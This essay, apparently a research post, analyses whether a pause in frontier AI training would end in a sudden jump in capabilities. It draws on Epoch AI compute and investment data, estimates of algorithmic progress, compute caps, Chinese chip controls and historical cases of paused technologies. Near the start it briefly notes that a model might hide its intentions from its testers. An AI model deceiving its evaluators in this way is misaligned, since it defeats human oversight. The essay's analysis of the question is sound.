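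Barnett's example of a pause that was extended is Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The suspension became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Barnett thought an AI pause would be even harder to end if companies first had to prove their models safe. He doubted that anyone could prove this within decades, because a model might hide its intentions from the people testing it.

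Barnett's main concern was how hard it would be to keep a pause going. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress could cancel the increase. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state. The entrepreneur Max Hodak raised the same fear on a panel in November 2026. After Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause, Hodak said that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

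Heninger answered in another 2023 essay that ordinary regulation can stop a technology for a long time. US rules made new nuclear plants uneconomic for decades, and the country didn't become a police state, nor did its economy stop growing. He acknowledged that software is easier to pass around than a reactor, and that his historical cases support a pause of about fifty years better than one of a thousand.

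A newer argument for permanence concerns investment. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a self-reinforcing rush of investment. It predicts that a pause would break that momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which investors lose interest and only the slow improvement of chips pushes AI forward. The essay favors going ahead now because it treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But if its prediction about investment is right, that is a strong argument against expecting a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause, because nobody would be funding one.

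In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI development, once stopped, would not restart for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and future generations will be as able to choose it as the present one. She admits she may be missing something.

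Grace and Barnett disagree less than it seems, because a pause that had no set end date and lasted ten years would be indefinite by his definition but not "extremely long" by hers. Her earlier work shows that a pause of intermediate length is realistic. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Work on a valuable technology can therefore stop for thirty years and then resume. Grace also criticised treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless.

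A sudden restart and a permanent pause can't both be the most likely outcome. Someone can consistently give each a 30% chance and worry about both, but evidence that bans tend to persist rather than collapse makes a permanent pause more likely and a sudden restart less likely. Barnett thought overhang could prolong a pause, since governments that foresaw a jump in capabilities would hesitate to lift the restrictions, or would lift them very slowly.

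Both fears do apply at once if a ban stays in force for decades while enforcement gradually fails, until somebody evades it with far better hardware and methods.

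## Whether usable compute builds up during a slowdown

A sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause would require a large stock of computing power. The size of that stock depends on how much computing a dollar buys, how much money companies spend, how many chips factories make, and whether companies have the buildings and electricity to run them. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, has estimates for all of these.

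According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for a little more than half of the growth, and better chips account for the rest.

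### Better chips and slow construction

Chips would almost certainly go on improving through a two-year pause. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over two years that is a 2.2-fold gain, compared with 1.7-fold at the older rate Belrose used. The gains are uneven. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, by October 2026, so a pause beginning now would come too late to prevent the next burst. (These figures use the chips' theoretical peak speeds, and real performance can differ a lot.)

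The number of chips depends more on demand, but supply responds slowly. In an analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait for more compute as their needs grow:

| What the developer needs | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | almost none |
| Tens of thousands of new chips | 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
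| A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

If a chipmaker cancels a new factory in the first month of a two-year pause, the lost chips would not have arrived until two or three years after the pause ended. Many data centres already under construction would open during the pause. A new gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one ready when training resumes has to start at about the time the pause begins. A pause with a firm end date therefore gives companies little reason to stop building, though an open-ended pause gives them much more.

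The lead-time analysis was written to argue that compute growth would soon slow even without a pause. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to lead times. On past trends, somebody would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. Some data centres are built much faster, such as xAI's first Colossus, which took 122 days. OpenAI's compute growth had not slowed by 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. If compute growth does slow, less hardware will accumulate during a pause than past trends imply.

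Buildings and electricity limit how much of the hardware anyone can use. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

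A pause might ease these limits by giving installation time to catch up with sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which only 12 to 16 million were running. Even if chip sales had stopped then, usable compute would have kept rising for months.

### From spare capacity to shortage

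Until recently, AI developers could draw on capacity built for other purposes. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman writes that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to AI chips. There were also huge amounts of digital text to train on, and most office work had already moved to computers, where AI could do it. Newman says AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That looks too high, because Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year gives less than 200-fold over the same period.

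By May 2026 the spare compute was gone. An AI agent can work for hours on a single request, and programmers often run many agents at once, so demand rose faster than supply. Providers tightened their usage limits. Rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling as the chips aged, began to rise sharply. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

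Memory is scarce too. Newman cites a forecast that AI would take more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the working memory in most computers, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Only three large companies make DRAM, and New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites the investment bank Jefferies as saying the shortage has given them unusual power over prices. As AI's share of production rises, less remains to divert from phones and laptops, so further growth needs new factories, which take a long time to build.

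The shortage can support either side of the overhang dispute. A pause that began now would start with almost no idle chips, and factories already near their limits couldn't suddenly double their output when it ended, which makes a jump less likely. But if developers stopped buying chips for training, customers already waiting because of the shortage would buy them instead, and factories would stay busy until demand had fallen a long way. The chips made in the meantime would still exist when training resumed.

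For a pause of about two years, the second reading is more convincing. The overhang objection is about the stock of chips at the end of a pause, and a shortage at the start is weak evidence about the size of that stock. The objection is weaker in assuming that chipmakers would keep producing. If they are short of capacity now because they feared overbuilding, a pause would make them more cautious.

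Supply was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100 equivalents. Those third-quarter shipments alone equal a tenth of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025.

### Moving chips from customers back to training

Chips that developers no longer needed for training would mostly go to customers, unless rules reserved them for something else. In one large transfer of this kind, xAI has already agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Newman says xAI couldn't make use of the site. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2.

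Chips that are busy serving customers can still be part of an overhang, because an overhang depends on how quickly developers could enlarge their training runs. Epoch AI calculates that 100 H100s running for two months at 30% of their peak speed perform somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP, so a million would perform more than 10^27. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025, with about half of that capacity in Amazon chips at a single site in Indiana. A million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days, or in two months using about 6% of their capacity. If governments capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, a company with that much compute would have a large overhang from the first day, even with every chip in use.

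Switching chips back to training has drawbacks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 data set covering more than 500 systems, attributes most of the growth in training compute to larger supercomputers, so chips scattered across many small sites may be of little help with the biggest runs. Customers would also notice the lost capacity. Newman writes that Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code, its programming agent, less capable at least three times while trying to free up capacity, and took more than a month to fix one of these problems.

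A developer could avoid taking chips from customers by using its new deliveries for training. If its fleet triples in a year, two thirds of the chips it has at the end are new, so it could devote most of its compute to training within about a year. If it were willing to cut customers off, the switch might take only weeks, plus the months needed for the training run.

A developer could also outbid other users for compute. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The rest went to uses such as running smaller companies' models and recommending social media posts. The share used by others is shrinking. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and if their compute grows a third faster than the world total, their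 share doubles in two and a half years. A pause that starts later would therefore leave developers less compute to buy from others.

### Would investors keep paying?

A pause would probably affect spending more than anything else. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, annual spending by the largest cloud companies rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect it to reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028, then change little until 2030.

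These companies can no longer pay for everything from their own earnings. Epoch AI estimated that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing only 23% (The Next Web, 2026). They increasingly borrow, issue shares and lease equipment (FactSet, 2026), which makes construction depend on investor sentiment. That sentiment had already worsened by late October 2026. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 12% in its worst day on the stock market.

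The economist Paul Krugman expects reluctant lenders and public hostility to make companies postpone or cancel many of their projects even without a pause (Krugman 2026, *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*). A month later, the investor David Cahn described AI shares falling even though he saw AI capabilities improving rapidly (Cahn 2026, *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*). So technical progress may not be enough to sustain investment.

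This gives some support to wolajacy, who predicts an "AI winter" on the grounds that markets are easily spooked. As an example, wolajacy cites the market's reaction to a recent crisis involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and considers that crisis narrow compared with a pause. A government ban on training frontier models would indeed affect far more of the AI industry.

Willison (2026) quotes another argument, from the policy writer Dean Ball, that developers must earn back a model's costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts them. Ball also doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred government-approved companies. But Ball was writing about restrictions on releasing models. A ban on training new ones could have the opposite effect if it applied to everyone, because the best existing models would stay ahead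 for longer and their owners could keep charging high prices. If only one developer paused, its competitors could still catch up.

Revenue from existing models would help sustain construction. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Its cash flow turned positive in the first half of the year. In October, Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong growth in cloud services as demand for AI surged (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Developers would also save the cost of large training runs.

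Still, one fast-growing company with $45 billion in revenue can't support $777 billion of annual investment, and companies are spending much of that money in the hope of larger sales later. Some of those sales would come from wider use of existing models, but others depend on better models that a pause would delay. Flat spending is therefore a more reasonable guess than either continued rapid growth or an AI winter, if companies can keep selling the models they have.

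The market analyst Ed Yardeni expects limits on finance, electricity and public tolerance to make the AI boom last longer, because companies would waste less money. He wasn't considering a pause in training, but his reasoning suggests that a modest fall in investment wouldn't necessarily turn into a collapse.

If investment collapsed, existing chips would become easier to get. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company would be willing to resell computing capacity if it bought too much. Evans (2026) points out that if AI in general turned out to need less capacity, everyone else would be selling theirs too. There would be fewer chips than if the boom had continued, but more of them would be cheap and idle, so a developer with cash could collect them for training.

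### A worked range for a two-year pause

Suppose a pause in frontier training runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times as large as 2025 sales, they add 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million when the pause begins.

The table assumes that a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, that chips take a constant share of capital spending, and that companies install everything they buy. It also generously assumes that no chips wear out, though four-year-old chips were still in demand in 2026. All quantities are in millions of H100 equivalents.

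| Spending on chips during the pause | Sold in 2027 | Sold in 2028 | Total at the end of 2028 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.7-fold a year, as before | 83 | 208 | 345 | 6.5-fold |
| Follows analysts' forecasts for the large cloud companies | 70 | 114 | 240 | 4.5-fold |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 50 | 74 | 175 | 3.3-fold |
| Halves in 2027, then falls to a tenth of its 2026 level | 25 | 7 | 85 | 1.6-fold |

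The scenario in the first row is unlikely with or without a pause, since it would require about $2.2 trillion of capital spending in 2028. The forecasts in the second row are a better guide to what would happen without a pause. A two-year pause would then end with between 1.6 times as much hardware as at the start, if investment collapses, and 4.5 times as much, if it holds up. Both figures are well below the 9-fold gain in the earlier illustration, which assumed that compute grew 3-fold a year. Better training methods would multiply the effect of the added hardware.

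If the forecasts represent normal growth, hardware still grows during the 24-month pause by about 19 months' worth under flat spending and by seven or eight months' worth under the collapse. Flat spending preserves so much of the growth because each year's purchases add to the existing stock, and the same money buys better chips than it did the year before.

Training runs could grow by more or less than the total stock of chips. A developer that doubled training's share of its compute after the pause would have 3.2 times as much training compute if investment had collapsed, or 9 times as much if spending had followed the forecasts. It could also have doubled that share without a pause, with the same downside for its customers. Frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, faster than the total stock has grown recently, but it can't outpace the stock forever.

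A collapse in investment would have its largest effect after the pause. Developers could quickly use the chips they already had, but new data centres would take another two years and new factories four or five. Catch-up might begin with one large training run and slow sharply once those chips were in use.

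## Whether algorithms keep improving while training is restricted

Even if investment held up, the world's stock of AI chips would grow only about 4.5-fold over a two-year pause. If training methods became six times as efficient every year, in line with one recent estimate, they would add a 36-fold gain over the same period. The size of any jump therefore now depends less on chipmakers than on whether researchers keep finding better methods and whether anyone can use them before the pause ends.

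### How fast methods improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much models have improved, work out how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, and credit the rest to better methods and data. Any error in the compute figures therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Anson Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of past algorithmic progress in 2024, using hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period. They assumed that all laboratories' methods were equally good at any one time, which a co-author admits is clearly false in Epoch AI's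 *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Critics have also argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, which the co-author calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Newer models are harder to compare, because they soon score close to 100% on any benchmark (a standard test of AI ability). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model should score 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed that

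ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. This is worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The range around that sixfold figure runs from no progress to 50-fold a year, mainly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold.

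In the same analysis, frontier models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year. With training compute fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). By this rough estimate, a cap on training compute that left research untouched might preserve a little over half of normal progress.

Other estimates mostly fall inside that wide range. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold once reinforcement learning is included, and it suspects that better training data accounts for most of this. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16-fold to 60-fold by drawing a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. This method comes closer to measuring how quickly followers reproduce existing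 abilities than how quickly leaders reach new ones.

In a December 2026 disclosure about Anthropic's training runs, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less, according to a Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic didn't give a figure for each model, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). If he is right, outsiders have attributed gains to compute that came from better methods, and estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on their figures are too low.

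### What the falling loss shows

The most dramatic recent data are the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The losses were all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The lines fall by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which gives their sevenfold acceleration.

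The graph is weaker evidence about methods than it looks, because larger training runs also lower the loss and the graph doesn't separate the two causes. It also doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, but o1 scores 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' way of combining benchmarks. However, 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in that index in 2026.

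The trend in Anthropic's losses changed much less. They fell by about 0.02 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, then by 0.025 in the seven months to November, about twice as fast. Even this comparison overstates the later pace, because it ends with an unreleased model, while the earlier figures are for released ones.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that would make OpenAI's acceleration a case of overhang. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had stored up, and used compute it already had for a series of larger runs over the next five or six months. gw considers this the explanation to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely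 true.

Two years at the old rate would lower the loss by 0.044, and OpenAI now achieves that in under four months. Stored research can therefore explain most of the acceleration only if methods had been improving much faster than the old rate suggests, or if the larger runs produced much of the improvement. Both are plausible for a company that couldn't get its large runs to succeed. If gw is right, a developer can use up two years of stored research within about half a year, which is close to what critics of a pause fear. But OpenAI's models kept improving through reinforcement learning during those two years, so the public never saw a standstill followed by a leap.

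### How much compute the research needs

A pause that took away the chips researchers use for experiments could also stop methods from improving. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting model, algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast.

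They applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts. When they also count researchers' labour, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

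Those results are for slower growth in compute. A pause might instead hold experimental compute fixed. The equation implies that methods would then keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β = 1, for example, a fixed number of chips adds the same amount of efficiency each year. If efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year beforehand, it would rise 3.5-fold over an entire two-year pause, compared with 12-fold without one.

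In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to expect a slowdown. They trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to perform as well. Together the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the neural network commonly used for language models before the transformer replaced it in the late 2010s. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

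Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress by comparing models of different sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimate that switching to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold, and that a better balance between model size and training data cut it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct. A developer limited to small runs would have gained far less from the same discoveries and might not have noticed how good they were. They therefore suggest that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

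The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Epoch AI calls it a heroic extrapolation to extend the results across five orders of magnitude in compute. The study also ends in 2023 and has no experiments on data quality or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also points out that AI abilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than methods that depend on scale.

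A method can take little compute to invent even if it needs a lot to deliver most of its benefit. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017, trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Finding a better balance between model size and training data took much more compute. DeepMind trained over 400 models to find it, some with more than 16 billion parameters. A cap on compute might have prevented DeepMind's discovery. It would have allowed the invention of the transformer but delayed most of its benefit, which is how an algorithmic overhang forms.

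In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who fears a permanent pause) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Among the innovations that needed significant compute, requirements doubled each year, so a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time.

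Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to two innovations. But research that takes little compute has reached frontier models. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, one contributor introduced Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). The Chinese company Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents were also contributing improvements to the contest.

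An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms have no effect until a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. If real methods behaved like this, models' test scores would stagnate during a pause while the overhang grew.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes China the nearest thing to a natural experiment on research with scarce compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first set of rules. DeepSeek's technical report implies a training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Five months after that model's release, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most of DeepSeek's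 tests with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI also cites a case in which DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, again using less training compute.

So a shortage of chips doesn't stop methods from improving. It is much harder to say how fast they would improve in a pause.

The controls never cut Chinese laboratories off from compute. Nvidia could legally sell H800s in China until October 2023, and companies also used stockpiles, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. Llama 3.1 405B was also an easy model to beat on efficiency. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* says it used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and thinks that including such models inflates the 60-fold estimate. No one knows what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips, and scarcity may even have helped by pushing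 it to find ways to use less compute.

The most serious confounder is that Chinese laboratories could learn from leading laboratories that were still making progress. They read American papers, and they could train on the answers of stronger models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. This technique, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% as much training compute. If every leading laboratory stopped, there would soon be nothing new to copy. The export controls are therefore better evidence about how quickly a rival could catch up with a paused leader than about how quickly the best models would improve after everyone had paused.

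### How soon a smaller rival could match a paused leader

Carlsmith uses the 8-month halving time to calculate how long compute limits could hold. If a leader stops and a rival with 10% of its compute carries on, the rival has to become ten times as efficient to catch up, which takes log2(10) = 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A rival with 1% of the compute needs twice as many halvings, or about four and a half years. In general, if methods become g times as efficient each year, a rival with a fraction s of the leader's compute catches up after ln(1/s)/ln(g) years.

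| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival with 10% of the compute | Rival with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 2.8-fold (8-month halving) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

At the sixfold rate, both waits are about two fifths shorter. The slowest rate in the table comes from Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. All the figures assume the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's and gets no more chips. A rival starting with 10% would need only 11 months if its compute doubled and methods improved sixfold each year.

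They also assume that methods keep improving as fast as they did when the whole industry was working on them, even though the industry has stopped. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause substantially reduces capabilities work and the compute available for experiments. A secret project would have to rely mostly on its own few chips and researchers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a rival with 1% of the compute would also gain less from each new method than the leader would have.

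AI could have the opposite effect by doing more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

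If research ran twice as fast during a pause, every wait in the table would halve. McCandlish says progress may keep accelerating without much larger training runs as AI takes over algorithmic research (IT之家). Whitfill and colleagues' equation can't represent this effect because compute is its only input. AIs doing research in large numbers would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments, so the effect should be much stronger in a big company that has stopped training but kept its data centres than in a hidden project with 1% of the compute.

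Carlsmith still thinks that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if the limits became stricter as methods improved. If methods improved sixfold a year, the limits would have to become 36 times stricter in two years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

### Which pauses would store up better methods

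A ban on the largest training runs would barely affect algorithmic research, though researchers could no longer test ideas at full scale. For one of their forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of a developer's combined research and training compute. If a ban freed that tenth for experiments, experimental compute would rise by about 11%.

Under a fixed cap, developers would still put each improvement in methods into the next model the cap allowed, so better methods wouldn't necessarily pile up unused. After two years at the sixfold rate, those models would already have the 36-fold gain, and lifting the cap would mainly add the gains from stored hardware, along with any extra benefit the new methods give in larger runs. Progress would continue more slowly during the pause, and the jump afterwards would be much smaller than if the gains from hardware and methods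 arrived together.

A cap of 10^26 FLOP might not slow progress much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its research could possibly stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the cap. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The cap could still hold those back.

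The largest algorithmic overhang would come from forbidding developers to train any more capable model but letting them research better training methods. A limit on pretraining loss would come close to this if developers obeyed it in spirit. They would find methods they weren't allowed to use, and could use the full 36-fold gain once the limit ended.

A halt to all capabilities research would store far less, provided that people complied. Some progress would leak through anyway. Work on making models cheaper to run, or on making them safer, can turn up better training methods, and academics might continue with small experiments. If a tenth of normal progress continued, measured in logarithms, methods would improve 1.4-fold over two years at the sixfold rate. If half continued, they would improve sixfold. (A waiting period on using new models for research would slow discovery without halting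 it.)

Carlsmith expects that a committed government could enforce such a halt fairly well at home. Checking whether a foreign rival is complying is much harder, and the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. Even a halt that everyone obeyed would leave the hardware overhang in place, as in Gan's scenario.

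## Whether other technologies leapt ahead after a pause

Chips and training methods would keep improving through many kinds of pause. People have also stopped work on other technologies while the inputs to those technologies improved. If those technologies usually leapt ahead once work resumed, history would support the overhang objection.

Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 search for AI Impacts covered two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which show a technology's average cost and output over time. An earlier AI Impacts project on sudden progress has 21 case studies, most of which track the best performance achieved to date. Together they provided several hundred graphs.

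He looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he tried to work out what caused it. He counted it as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause, and better inputs caused the growth afterwards. An input could be anything important that the technology relied on, such as engines for vehicles, or even a country's general industrial capacity. He also tried to think of bans that governments had later reversed completely.

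Heninger looked at whether other technologies leapt ahead after a pause, and his one-word summary was "No." Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many showed a pause followed by growth at the same speed or slower. Jumps in progress more often followed acceleration than stagnation. Heninger concluded that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if anyone lifted the ban at all. He still thought overhang was plausible enough to worry about.

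### The cases he found

The closest match was the land speed record. John Cobb set a record of 368 mph in August 1939 and raised it to 394 mph in 1947. Nobody beat that for 16 years. Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet-powered car in August 1963, and by November 1965 he had reached 601 mph.

Heninger's explanation is that the Second World War diverted industry away from racing while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. When drivers finally used them, they gained from years of improvement at once. A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 reaches about 730 mph by late 1965, and the jet cars closed a little more than half of the gap to that trend. Progress then slowed again, and the record was only 633 mph in 1983.

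The war can't explain the whole delay, because most of it came after 1947. The sport's rules probably contributed, because since 1924 they had required the engine to drive the wheels, which a jet engine doesn't do. Officials at first refused to recognise Breedlove's record and accepted jet cars only in late 1964, by which time drivers had already passed 530 mph. Money mattered too. Heninger notes that few people put serious resources into the record, and that somebody might have built a jet car earlier if more people had. AI companies have far more money and would have a stronger reason to use better inputs as soon as they could.

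The graph for optical fibre looked most like an overhang. Performance stalled and then shot back up to its old trend, although nobody had restricted the technology. Engineers usually moved from one generation of cable to the next by making a single big change, but the fourth generation needed three changes that worked only together, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as each design reached its limits and physicists invented another.

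Heninger sets these two cases aside because their pauses had internal causes. They more closely match gw's account of OpenAI's trouble with pretraining.

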